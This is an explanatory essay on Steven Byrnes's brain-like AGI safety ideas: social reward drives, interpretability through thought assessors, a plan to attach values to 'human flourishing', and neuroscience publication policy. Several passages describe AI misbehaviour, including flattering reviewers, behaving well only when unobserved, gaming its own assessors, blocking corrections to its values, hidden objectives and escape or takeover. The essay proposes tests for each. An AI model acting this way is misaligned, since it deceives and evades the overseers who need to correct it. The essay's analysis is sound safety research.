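Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, brought a similar idea to a much wider audience in August 2025. At a conference in Las Vegas, he argued that people would not be able to keep a more intelligent AI submissive. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts", although he admitted he didn't know how.

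Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AIs. LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own plan for hardwired objectives, and suggested empathy and submission to humans as two of them.

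Li's concern about agency matters because a good mother often overrules her baby. An AGI that saw adults as babies might protect them from every risk, including ones they wanted to take. Maternal care is also selective. Many animal mothers attack anything that threatens their young, and mice sometimes kill their own pups. Byrnes doesn't think an AGI needs a separate drive for love, because he expects the engineering to be much the same as for Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

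### Enforced happiness

If the AGI's only social drive were Sympathy Reward, it would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. It might drug them, or replace them with whatever could feel the most pleasure. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting people's wishes.

The two drives would need the right balance. With very strong sympathy, the AGI would force happiness on everyone, and with very weak sympathy, the drive would have no effect. Byrnes concludes that a safe range should exist in between, but he doesn't know where it is. The range might also change as the AGI became more powerful. Suppose that drugging people would increase their pleasure by 10 units, and that the AGI gives this a weight of 0.2, for a gain of 2. If the loss of pride counts as 4, the AGI won't drug them. If it later invents a drug that produces 100 units of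 pleasure, the gain at the same weight rises to 20, and the AGI will drug them unless the loss of pride also grows.

A project could test for this failure by giving the AGI cases in which people choose discomfort, such as a runner in the last miles of a marathon or a widow who refuses medication because she wants to grieve. If the AGI kept trying to make them comfortable after they had refused, that would be an early sign of the problem.

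An AGI that respected social norms might also shift those norms gradually, until people accepted a life of constant pleasure. Byrnes once thought this problem might be unsolvable. He now expects that an AGI with foresight could notice where its actions were leading and stop, if it cared about the result.

### Who counts as a person

An AGI could also care about too few things or too many. It might care as little about some people as most of us do about bacteria, or it might spend resources trying to make teddy bears happy. Byrnes would tune its detectors to respond to people but not to animals, and rely on people's concern for animals to protect the animals.

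The detectors would only be a starting point. People sometimes begin to care about bees after reading about them. Some people also escape the discomfort of sympathy by no longer seeing the sufferer as a person, and an AGI might do the same.

Programmers could test this by having the AGI divide its help between a person who communicates only in plain text and an animated character with an expressive face. They should also include people whose faces or voices are rare in the training data. If the AGI favoured the animated character, that would show that its concern depends too much on appearances. Other AIs might pose a more serious problem, because an AGI that counted millions of copies of itself as people could put their interests ahead of ours.

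### Good conduct under great power

Byrnes worries that Approval Reward might work only among people of similar power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might be certain that no one would ever catch it. If it wanted admiration, it could also alter people's brains so that they admired it more.

Against this, Byrnes notes that some people care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, even though they can't gain anything by manipulating a character who doesn't exist. He adds that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. He concludes that his honesty depends more on pride than on fear of discovery. He thinks an AGI could keep such pride after gaining great power, but only if it had acquired that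 pride in the right way.

Experiments on whether power corrupts people give mixed evidence. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported in 2015 that leaders in a game took more money at their group's expense when they had more followers and more freedom to choose the payments. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that feeling powerful made people less selfish if being moral was an important part of their identity, and more selfish if it wasn't. The second finding fits Byrnes's view of pride, though the stakes were small and the participants still lived in a society with laws.

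Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew remained fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. Lee's critics point out that his government detained opponents without trial. His power also had limits, so his case provides little evidence about an AGI that no one could remove.

A project could vary how likely the AGI thinks it is that anyone will check its work. If it broke a rule in 1% of jobs when it expected a 20% chance of discovery, in 4% when the chance was 5%, and in 20% when the chance was 1%, its good behaviour would depend largely on fear of being caught. A steady rate would be more encouraging, but the AGI might have realised it was being tested.

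Psychopathy shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, since some people plan well but care little about others. It also suggests measuring empathy both with and without prompting. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed offenders with psychopathy videos of people's hands hurting or caressing each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to empathise. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* studied the other extreme, people who had made costly sacrifices for others. Their brain responses to a stranger's pain and to their own were more alike than other people's were, but this difference disappeared when the researchers prompted everyone to empathise.

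An AGI could show excellent empathy when an examiner asks for it and hardly any otherwise. Examiners should therefore also give it an unrelated task and let it come across someone in trouble along the way.

### Values that change

Suppose a program continually labels actions as honest or dishonest, and these labels shape how the AGI feels about honesty. The labels may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, such as after a new technology is invented, and the AGI's feelings would then be wrong too. If the programmers stop the labeling, the AGI's feelings will stay attached to old ideas whose meaning changes as it learns. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

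Programmers face a similar choice about whether to let the AGI's values change. Making its opposition to torture permanent, for example, gives them some certainty but may also prevent moral progress. If they leave its values open, they can't predict what it will want in a century. Byrnes finds both options unattractive, but leans towards letting values change because human societies already work that way. He hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about most.

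A project could keep old copies of the AGI and show them the current version's plans. If an older copy objected strongly, the project would know that the AGI had changed, but not whether it had changed for the worse. After all, someone from 1700 might object just as strongly to a society without slavery.

### Whether a loving upbringing would be enough

A common suggestion is to raise an AGI in a kind family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that some of the animals later injured their owners. Children respond to affection as they do partly because innate drives make them want it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that if programmers knew how to make an AI become kind in response to a kind upbringing, they could more easily make it kind regardless of its upbringing.

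Experience still matters once the drives are in place. Many children from Romania's orphanages, for example, had severe difficulties. In a 2016 report on 561 adoptive families, Luke Hyde and colleagues found that children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more likely to show little guilt or empathy at 27 months, despite having hardly any contact with those mothers. The effect was weaker when adoptive mothers gave the children more praise and encouragement.

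David Jilk, Randall O'Reilly and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that developers work out the human social drives, build them into an AGI and then raise it among people. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but may not be necessary. He expects the influence of an AGI's childhood to fade, but a young AGI might do something irreversible or rewrite its own code, so its early experience could have permanent effects.

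### The case for trusting it

Every generation already entrusts the future to its children, who have these social drives and will have values their parents can't predict. Byrnes argues that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI should be able to as well, and that if people can't, we are in trouble with or without AGI.

Programmers would have some advantages over parents. They could leave out spite and the drives that make teenagers rebel, and make sympathy stronger than it is in any person. They could also run the same AGI through thousands of situations and adjust its settings before giving it any power, which no one can do with a human leader.

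The AGI might not need perfect human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that if it followed a rule against seizing power, people would have time to correct many of its other mistakes.

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Sotala gives a reason to expect progress on safety without separate work on it. He notes that people often enjoy doing what they expect others, even strangers, to want. If simulating someone's wishes naturally makes fulfilling them pleasant, then an AI that got better at understanding people might also become kinder. But con artists and some psychopaths understand people well and exploit them, so understanding can't always be enough.

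The comparison with future generations has a weakness too. Children take over gradually, and no single child takes over everything. Each generation also contains many people who can vote out, arrest or outlive its worst leaders. The argument would be much stronger for many different AGIs that grew in power slowly, but competition among them might favour the most ruthless. The argument is weakest for a single AGI that became superintelligent within months, which is the case Byrnes considers most likely.

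### The truth-seeking adviser

Byrnes assumes that other groups would soon be able to build a dangerous superintelligence, so a safe AGI would have to help protect the world within months. The programmers would also need to know how to give it the right motives, and people would have to accept the plan. He considers four possible motives:

| What the AGI wants | Byrnes's main objection |
|---|---|
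| To work out how to deal with superintelligence and discuss the options with people | People might not believe it. |
| To solve one technical problem | He can't think of one whose solution would protect the world. |
| To protect the world by itself | It would escape human control, and any flaw in its values could shape the whole future. |
| To help people with whatever they are already doing | It would tend to please them, and few of them are working on this danger. |

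Byrnes prefers the adviser. It could read every book and website but not change them, and it would enjoy finding out the truth and explaining it, even to people who didn't want to hear it. It would get this character from the desire-first kind of pride, along with enough of the other social drives to understand what people care about. The plan doesn't require anyone to do anything alarming, so he expects it to appeal even to people who don't believe AGI could cause human extinction.

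Byrnes still expects it to fail. The adviser might reach wrong conclusions or find no solution, as people with the same temperament often do. It might decide that it had to develop a dangerous technology in order to understand it. It might escape and take over if it cared too much about the future, or spend its time on unimportant questions if it cared too little. Byrnes thinks some level of concern would avoid both problems, because some people seem to have it.

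Even a correct and honest adviser might have little effect. Byrnes believes that protecting the world will require drastic measures, and he doubts that people would accept them on an AGI's word. The AGI could earn their trust with accurate forecasts or mathematical proofs, though success on questions with checkable answers wouldn't prove that it was honest about the others. It might also become extremely persuasive, but then it could convince people of a false answer as easily as a true one. A project could ask several separately trained advisers the same question. Disagreement would show that at least one was wrong, but if they all had the same flaw in their reward function, they might all give the same bad advice.

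## Inspecting what the system has learned

If programmers can't tell from an AGI's advice whether the AGI is honest, they will want to look inside it. They would mostly find its world model, which would hold about 100 gigabytes of learned information at Byrnes's upper estimate for an adult brain. Some patterns of activity would represent cats, taxes or the programmers themselves, but none would be labeled, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned.

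The signals from the thought assessors to the drives are much easier to monitor. There are far fewer of them, and programmers know what each one means because they chose what each assessor had to predict.

### What the assessors reveal

Suppose the truth-seeking adviser has drafted a reply to its programmers. One of its drives rewards understanding and another rewards people's approval, and each drive has its own assessor. The draft has a total value of 0.6, of which 0.1 comes from understanding and 0.5 from approval. The programmers should suspect flattery, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind the draft. Byrnes points out that this kind of check works no matter how many steps separate a thought from the drive that makes it attractive.

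Programmers could also immediately change the balance between drives, much as nausea can make even the idea of cake unpleasant. But an AGI that wanted to achieve its current goals would have a reason to stop them.

Byrnes suggests adding perhaps 30,000 assessors just for monitoring, one for each word in a dictionary. A screen could then show, for example, that the AGI's current plan had something to do with passports. He doesn't know how much computing power this would take, but thinks it might be very little. False alarms could be a bigger problem. If each assessor made a mistake on one thought in a thousand, every thought would cause about 30 false alarms. The assessors might be more useful for searching the AGI's records after an incident.

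Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", because programmers can learn from the assessors only what they thought to ask about. An "escape" assessor trained on prison films might not respond to a plan to rent a server. The AGI might also learn to influence its assessors, as people can make themselves cry by imagining something sad. Training would encourage this if the assessors affected the AGI's reward, so Byrnes would keep the dictionary assessors out of the reward function. Inspectors would have to read the world model to find plans that no one had anticipated.

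### Readable patterns in brains

Neuroscientists have read parts of the brain's world model. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. By 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton could use the activity of about a hundred cells to work out where a rat was. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points in a triangular pattern across the floor.

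Some cells represent more abstract things. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded about 200 neurons in the face-selective areas of monkeys' brains and used the recordings to reconstruct the faces the monkeys were looking at.

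These researchers knew where the rat was or which picture was on the screen, so they could match the neural activity to the location or picture. Someone inspecting an AGI would have no such guide if it were thinking about a new theory of physics. A neuron that responds to Halle Berry may also respond to many things that no one showed the patient.

Engineers could make a world model easier to read by choosing how it stores knowledge. In Dileep George's cognitive maps, a programmer can list the clones and see which actions lead from one to another. A programmer could also draw what Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's system, has learned about a mug, but neither system has had to represent a concept like honesty.

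*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that an AGI might store all its knowledge in a consistent format. If so, anyone who worked out the format could interpret the whole world model at once. The essay draws on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds tend to learn the same concepts because they learn from the same regularities in the world. A commenter objected that an AGI might have several rough versions of a human concept and give them different weights, or might lack the concept.

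### Finding concepts in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers already look for concepts inside language models. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, takes the list of thousands of numbers that makes up one layer's activity and learns to rebuild it by adding together a few entries from a much larger dictionary. The researchers then look at which texts activate each entry and label it. In 2024 Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and when it increased that entry's activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

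Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the field had a real chance of creating something like a precise MRI scan for AI. A test that year gave this some support. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. The training data helped the successful teams a lot, but a brain-like AGI's years of experience might be much harder to search.

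A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, uses one network to describe a model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the relevant information. An auditor using this method uncovered a model's hidden motivation only 12% to 15% of the time, though this was apparently better than existing techniques.

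*The Story So Far*, a 2026 account of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how earlier optimism faded. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. An entry that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Such a vague label would be a poor basis for deciding what an AGI should value.

### Byrnes's four objections

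Byrnes supports interpretability research, but in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he gives four reasons not to depend on it.

**Some knowledge may be hard to describe.** A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of learned habits that no one could easily put into words. An AGI might manipulate people in a similar way, without its world model containing any single entry that inspectors could label "manipulation".

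**There would be millions of entries.** Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion. Labelling 30 million entries at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Other AIs could do most of the labelling, but people would then have to trust their labels.

**The system would change as it ran.** It could change a lot, as brains do. In a 2013 study, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues tracked place cells in mice for several weeks. Only 15% to 25% of the cells that encoded location on one day also did so on another, although the researchers could still work out where the mouse was from the cells as a group. Labels on single cells would soon have gone out of date, so inspectors of an AGI may need methods that read large groups of cells and can be recalibrated repeatedly.

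Competitors would keep working while a project paused its AGI for inspection. If the project paused for a day after each week of work, it would lose an eighth of the AGI's running time, which it might accept. If each inspection took a month, the AGI would run for less than a fifth of the time. The project could inspect a saved copy while the AGI kept working, but the results would always be a month out of date.

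Byrnes argues that the four problems would remain even if a brain-like AGI's world model were easier to understand than a language model, as some people expect. In an online discussion, he compared preferring the more readable system to preferring a 100-kilometre asteroid over a 150-kilometre one. If the only obstacle to inspection is time, the comparison understates the benefit of readability, because a more readable system would need shorter pauses.

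### The "mediocre alignment" plan

If inspectors could reliably find even one concept, they might be able to make the AGI care about it. Byrnes set out how in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He starts with a person who comes to love the moon because someone they greatly admire loves it. They might collect pictures of the moon, apply to become an astronaut, and try to stop a villain from blowing it up. Byrnes would give an AGI a similar attachment to human flourishing:

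1. Train the AGI until it understands ordinary human ideas, but stop before it is willing and able to hide its thoughts or copy itself. It could spend the early part of this training watching videos, with no ability to act.
2. Play videos in which people talk about human flourishing, and record which artificial neurons become active.
3. Check what those neurons represent by studying when else they are active and what they connect to.
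4. Edit the value function to give this pattern a very high value, and set all other values to zero or let them fade.
5. Limit later learning so that no other value can overtake this one, then let the AGI act.

The plan assumes that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts:

value of a thought = sum of (weight of each part × value of that part)

If flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0, a plan with a weight of 0.4 on flourishing scores 4, while a plan to count paperclips scores 0.

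Byrnes chose flourishing over "I am being helpful" because of what he calls the first-person problem. A video can show Alice deceiving Bob, but it doesn't show the AGI itself deceiving anyone. An AGI that disliked deception by anyone might take over the world to stop people from lying. One commenter suggested using labelled videos of the AGI's own actions. That might work, but people would have to label the actions correctly, and they could miss some of the AGI's lies.

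Byrnes had no strong reason to expect the plan to succeed or to fail. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more hopeful and calls it one of two unusually specific and practical proposals, though no one has tested it. In December 2025 Byrnes still listed it as an example of one of his two general approaches to alignment, but he had become more pessimistic about it.

### How the plan could fail

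The neurons that programmers find might represent people saying "human flourishing", or people saying it in videos. The AGI would then want people to talk about human flourishing more. Inspectors should catch this mistake in the third step of the plan if their tools are good enough.

Setting all other values to zero could also make the AGI incompetent. It might let its battery run down unless it reasoned, each time, that charging would eventually help people. Byrnes therefore expects it to need a learning rule that gives some value to useful steps. But such a rule would also give value to money and computing power, and the AGI might come to want them for their own sake.

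The hardest problem is that the concept can shift. An AGI's idea of human flourishing is a loose collection of associations that usually occur together. Suppose it scores health, friendship, laughter and comfort from 0 to 10 each, and adds 10 points if the people are real. The best real society it can create scores 6 on each quality, for a total of 34. A computer game full of contented characters scores 9 on each, for a total of 36, so the AGI prefers the game. Byrnes mentions a similar outcome, in which the AGI replaces humanity with an endless version of The Sims. The AGI might also prevent society from changing, because any change would make the world match its concept less well.

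In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that people underestimate this danger because of an illusion. When we ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, we consult our own feelings about right and wrong, so the concept seems to adapt well to new cases. An AGI without human-like social drives would lack those feelings and have only the associations it had learned for the concept.

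A commenter replied that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. The commenter also thought much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, since for most of history people felt little compassion for slaves they saw every day. Byrnes had argued in a footnote that even science-fiction cases are familiar to language models, because the internet is full of such stories. He thinks the modern world would have been far stranger to an ancient Egyptian than these cases are to a language model, and that an AGI could change the world at least as much.

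Byrnes doesn't expect the AGI to cheat by convincing itself that people are already flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its present values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't be satisfied with a paper circle on the ceiling. A commenter pointed out that people fool themselves in this way all the time.

### The updating dilemma

When a concept shifts, programmers face the visceral reaction updating dilemma again, because an AGI's values can go wrong whether programmers keep correcting them or freeze them. Suppose reviewers label the AGI's statements as honest or dishonest, and each label corrects a fifth of the error in its feelings about that kind of statement. A convincing falsehood starts with a value of −0.5 because it resembles other lies, but the reviewers believe it and label it honest, which counts as 1. The value rises to −0.2 after one such label, 0.04 after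 two and about 0.84 after ten, by which point the AGI has learned to value whatever convinces the reviewers.

If the programmers stop labeling early, the AGI may have learned not to mislead people, but not whether it is allowed to mislead the software that reads and negotiates for them.

Programmers could allow some corrections and block others, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though no one would ever know. In his model, the circuits behind compassion learn what a person is when people are present. When no one is present, the circuits still respond to the idea of people but are not retrained. A project could update the AGI's feelings about honesty only on questions where the reviewers had checked the facts. But Byrnes adds in *Notes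 on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that pausing updates does not by itself produce kindness and can also preserve a phobia.

The AGI might block corrections too. A man who has spent years working to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. An AGI could protect its values in the same way, whether they are good or bad.

Byrnes thinks programmers may be able to detect when the AGI's concepts are breaking down. Its assessors might disagree in new ways, or its opinion of a plan might keep switching between good and bad. He is less sure what should happen next. An AGI that rejected every doubtful plan might never do anything, and its programmers would probably reduce its caution until it became useful. They could make the AGI stop and ask for guidance, but they would have to understand its question. An AGI that wanted to ask for guidance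 would do better, but its idea of guidance could also shift.

Byrnes still leans towards continuing the corrections. His AI adviser would delay part of the problem by thinking about new technologies before anyone used them, but it could change its concepts a great deal just by thinking about philosophy.

### Tests for each failure

| Possible failure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern represents the words "human flourishing". | Show people living well without anyone using the phrase, then an advert that uses it to sell something. | The pattern responds more strongly to the advert. |
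| The concept has shifted. | Have the AGI rate the same 1,000 situations every month. | Its ratings change, and it can't give reasons that people accept. |
| Useful steps have become goals. | Give it a task that it can complete only by giving up computing power. | It keeps the computing power and abandons the task. |
| It has learned to please its reviewers. | Give the reviewers a false belief that the AGI can see is false. | It agrees with them. |
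| Its frozen values are out of date. | Describe a new technology and compare its judgement with those of people who have studied the case. | It is confident but misses a harm that most of them recognise. |
| The inspectors are missing a hidden plan. | Ask them to examine copies, some of which colleagues have trained to have a secret goal. | They overlook many of the altered copies. |

Inspectors should know how often they miss a hidden plan before they rely on a clean result. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the AGI has a hidden plan, and their methods detect 15% of such plans with no false alarms. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 46%.

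## Deciding which neuroscience findings to publish

Researchers would need years to improve their methods of inspecting an AGI, and a neuroscience paper could leave them with less time. If someone published a working explanation of how the cortex learns, any competent group of programmers could try to build a brain-like AGI, even if no one knew how to make it safe. If the AGI needed little hardware, more groups could afford to try. No one yet knows how the cortex learns, but Byrnes expects someone to reverse-engineer or reinvent its algorithm eventually.

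Authors may not recognise that their paper is dangerous, because one piece of the algorithm may do nothing impressive without the others. Suppose developers need three more ideas, which researchers would normally publish in 2030, 2033 and 2036. If the 2030 idea comes out two years early, developers still have to wait until 2036, but if the 2036 idea comes out in 2030, they have all three by 2033. No author can be sure in advance which idea will come last.

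Jeff Hawkins, who publishes his theories of the cortex, thinks such work is safe because a cortex has no goals of its own. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes paraphrases him as comparing a cortex to a map lying on a table. Byrnes agrees about a cortex by itself, but points out that Hawkins also expects people to attach drives to it and has little to say about how to design them.

### Byrnes's sorting rule

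Byrnes thinks that research on how the brain learns from rewards would mostly help people build AGI, while research on how the brain calculates those rewards would mostly help them give an AGI decent motives. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he concludes that researchers should work out the hypothalamus and brainstem long before the cortex. If the cortex came first, programmers might want to make a powerful AI compassionate but not know how.

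The rule assumes that intelligence doesn't depend on social drives. Byrnes argues that high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people and people with schizophrenia all have general intelligence, although their social instincts differ greatly. If he is right, a paper on how sympathy works would do little to speed up AGI. For the same reason, developers who only want a capable system can ignore sympathy, so safety funders may have to pay for research on it.

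Neuroscientists interested in AI already focus mostly on the cortex, which Byrnes thinks is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem because it is more uniform. Unless priorities change, researchers will probably understand the cortex first, and that knowledge is the more dangerous of the two.

Adam Marblestone recalls in Asterisk's essay that he earlier proposed that the cortex needs many specific cost functions to become intelligent. If it does, the rule is less reliable, because a paper describing those functions could supply a missing ingredient of AGI. Byrnes allows for something like this, since he expects an AGI to need some innate signals that help set up its learning system.

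### Dopamine, curiosity and brain maps

Dopamine research can be about learning, such as a study of how dopamine strengthens connections in the striatum, or about where rewards come from, such as a study of which hypothalamic cells excite dopamine neurons when a mouse rejoins its sister. Both involve dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem, so an author can't sort papers by brain region alone. If one experiment produced both kinds of finding, the author could publish the circuit from the hypothalamus and hold back a new learning rule. Holding back another confirmation that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors would be pointless, because that is already in textbooks.

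Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need an innate curiosity drive early in training, before it knew enough to look for information on purpose. Game-playing programs struggled with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, until researchers also rewarded them for finding new things. A paper on the brain's curiosity circuits could therefore help researchers make AI more capable.

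Curiosity might not be enough, since a system could spend for ever studying the shapes of clouds. Byrnes suspects that an AGI would also need a drive to pay attention to people, speech or technology. This complicates his rule. He suggests starting the search for the circuits behind sympathy with the brain's face detector, but that detector may also help direct an infant's learning. Publishing findings about these drives would probably add little danger, because researchers have already published a lot on artificial curiosity, and ordinary software can recognise faces and speech. A study of how the brain reduces curiosity might help with safety, because Byrnes thinks programmers could switch curiosity off once an AGI had learned to seek information for a purpose.

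**Connectomes** are harder to sort, because a map of a whole brain includes both the learning areas and the circuits behind innate drives. Byrnes thinks more maps of the cortex would reveal little about its algorithm, because they would mostly show what one animal had already learned. A programmer could likewise learn little about a network's training method from the numbers in the trained network. He expects much more from maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Researchers have neglected most of these circuits, except where they matter for a disease such as obesity.

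In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also want maps of whole mammalian brains. They argue that the fragments of cortex mapped so far can't guide AI development because they leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

Byrnes's reassurance about the cortex applies less well to a series of maps. Comparing maps of the same area in trained and untrained animals might reveal how learning changes connections. AI could also extract more from each map. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to help researchers build simulations that predict how neural circuits behave. The same tools would help with the hypothalamus, so maps could speed up both safety and capabilities. A funder who mainly wants the safety benefit should therefore fund maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem before more maps of the cortex.

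### The hope that emulation comes first

Some people want complete brain maps early because they hope to emulate a human brain, with a known person's motives, before anyone builds AGI. But Byrnes expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI, and that someone would probably do so first.

If researchers already had complete human connectomes when someone figured out how the cortex works, Byrnes thinks emulation might arrive almost as early as brain-like AGI. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might be a few years when emulations existed but brain-like AGI did not.

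Byrnes also gives reasons why emulation might still take years longer. AGI programmers can replace a part of the brain they don't understand with software of their own, but an emulation has to preserve a person's memories. Its makers might have to translate those memories into a form that suits computer chips, which could lose some information. They might also need data that a connectome leaves out, such as gene activity inside neurons. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for decades, but he notes that turning it into an emulation has proved difficult.

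Byrnes wrote in a post that it was not crazy to hope for a primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. An engineer who works on brain mapping at Princeton commented that even a whole mouse connectome within about a decade was possible but somewhat optimistic, because people still had to correct the automated maps by hand. The engineer firmly expected AGI to arrive well before brain emulation.

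Emulation might not make the world safe even if it came first. One commenter warned that emulated people could invent a dangerous AGI before anyone had set up defences against it. Another suggested that even a very slow emulation could be useful, because an AI could study it to learn what people value.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most emulation research but makes a possible exception for connectomics and other work that doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. Finding the social circuits is a stronger reason than emulation to map brains early, because it could help with safety even if emulation never worked.

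### What researchers publish now

When McCaleb announced Astera's expanded AGI programme in February 2026, he committed it to open science. He argued that distributed work across the field advances AGI better than keeping insights private. A Forbes article reposted by QOSHE suggests that this policy may also attract researchers. It compares Astera to the early OpenAI, which gave up its openness as it needed more money and faced more competition.

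Astera's engineers hope to turn discoveries about the brain into code, so its policy appears to cover the kind of finding that worries Byrnes most. Byrnes, who works there, says that Hawkins, LeCun, Richard Sutton and practically everyone in academia are also committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly, though this may change. He tries to say as little as possible about the details of the cortical algorithm, and admits he hasn't always done this. His series still explains at length how he thinks the brain's learning system fits together, so he evidently accepts some risk for the sake of safety research.

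Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. An AMI vice-president, for example, declined to discuss the company's products. Secrecy may slow competitors, but it also prevents outside safety researchers from examining a company's designs.

### Arguments for openness

Publishing lets other people find mistakes. Programmers who base a reward function on a theory of the brain need to know whether the theory is correct, and Byrnes wants more people to check his neuroscience. Safety researchers would also struggle to prepare for a learning algorithm they had never seen.

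Secrecy could harm patients as well. Jain and Lichtman hope that brain maps will reveal subtle wiring patterns that identify neurological and psychiatric diseases. Many of these diseases affect the cortex, so a ban on publishing cortical research would do great harm to medicine. Restricting only research on general learning algorithms would do much less harm, because doctors can often use a finding about a disease without knowing how to build an artificial cortex.

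Publishing could also stop one company from gaining enormous power through a discovery no one else understood. This argument is strongest if developers can control what they build. If brain-like AGI is ruthless by default, publishing would increase the number of groups that could cause a catastrophe.

A result is hard to keep secret in a large field because other groups may soon discover it too. Suppose a laboratory withholds a result while ten other groups work on the same problem, each with an independent 20% chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With only two other groups, it is 36%. Secrecy therefore delays an unusual idea, which few others are pursuing, for longer than an obvious next step.

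Safety researchers disagree about how much to keep secret. Some would discuss nearly all new ideas about AI only with people they trust, because far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to make it safe. Others think strict secrecy would slow safety research more than it would slow the AI companies. One participant in this debate argued that a few major ideas account for most scientific progress. If so, researchers could publish most of their work and still hold back the most dangerous results.

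### What to ask before publishing

An author or funder could assume that a finding should be public unless these questions reveal a serious problem:

1. Could a programmer use it to build a system that learns better? A precise rule for how cortical connections change needs more caution than a scan showing which areas are active.
2. Could it help someone write or test a safer reward function? The circuit that makes a mouse seek company is a good candidate for publication.
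3. How soon would someone else publish it? If the answer is a few months, withholding it will achieve little.
4. Who needs the details? A doctor may need the data from an experiment but not the algorithm that a theorist inferred from it.

Funders should ask these questions before they pay for an experiment. By the time a paper is ready, students, colleagues and conference audiences may already know the result.

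Few people know enough to answer all four questions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a field split into separate research cultures, with no strong theory of when brain-inspired methods make AI safer. A funder could appoint a small panel in advance, made up of a neuroscientist, an engineer who builds learning systems and a safety researcher, none of whom would benefit from publication. A researcher with a finding should first describe it to the panel in general terms, because every full explanation gives the idea to another person. If the panel can't agree, a short delay is safer than immediate publication because no one can undo publication.

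The author may also be able to publish only part of the work. *Confusion about neuroscience/cognitive science as a danger* asks whether researchers should avoid translating brain science into ideas that AI developers can use. An author could publish measurements without taking that step, though another theorist might take it later. There are several other options:

| What the author holds back | What other people still get | Main weakness |
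|---|---|---|
| The algorithm inferred from the data | The measurements and their medical uses | Another theorist may work it out. |
| Code and exact settings | An explanation that they can criticise | A skilled programmer may be able to rebuild the system. |
| The cortical part of a brain map | The hypothalamus and brainstem | Researchers lose data on diseases of the cortex. |
| The whole paper, for six months | Everything, after the delay | The time is wasted unless someone uses it for safety work. |

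Biologists considered partial release in 2011, after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. But no one had a working system for sharing those details with the health researchers who needed them. The board changed its advice after reviewing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. A neuroscience funder should therefore decide who can see restricted findings before it has any such findings. Leaving out details might also be less effective at preventing people from reproducing an algorithm than a virus, because programmers can test their guesses on a computer without a secure laboratory.

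If a funder asks an author to delay publishing a paper, it should pay safety researchers to use the time, perhaps by testing reward functions on small systems that run the paper's new algorithm. The funder could protect the author's credit by keeping a dated copy of the paper and confirming the date if another group publishes first.

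## Harder or easier to align than a language model

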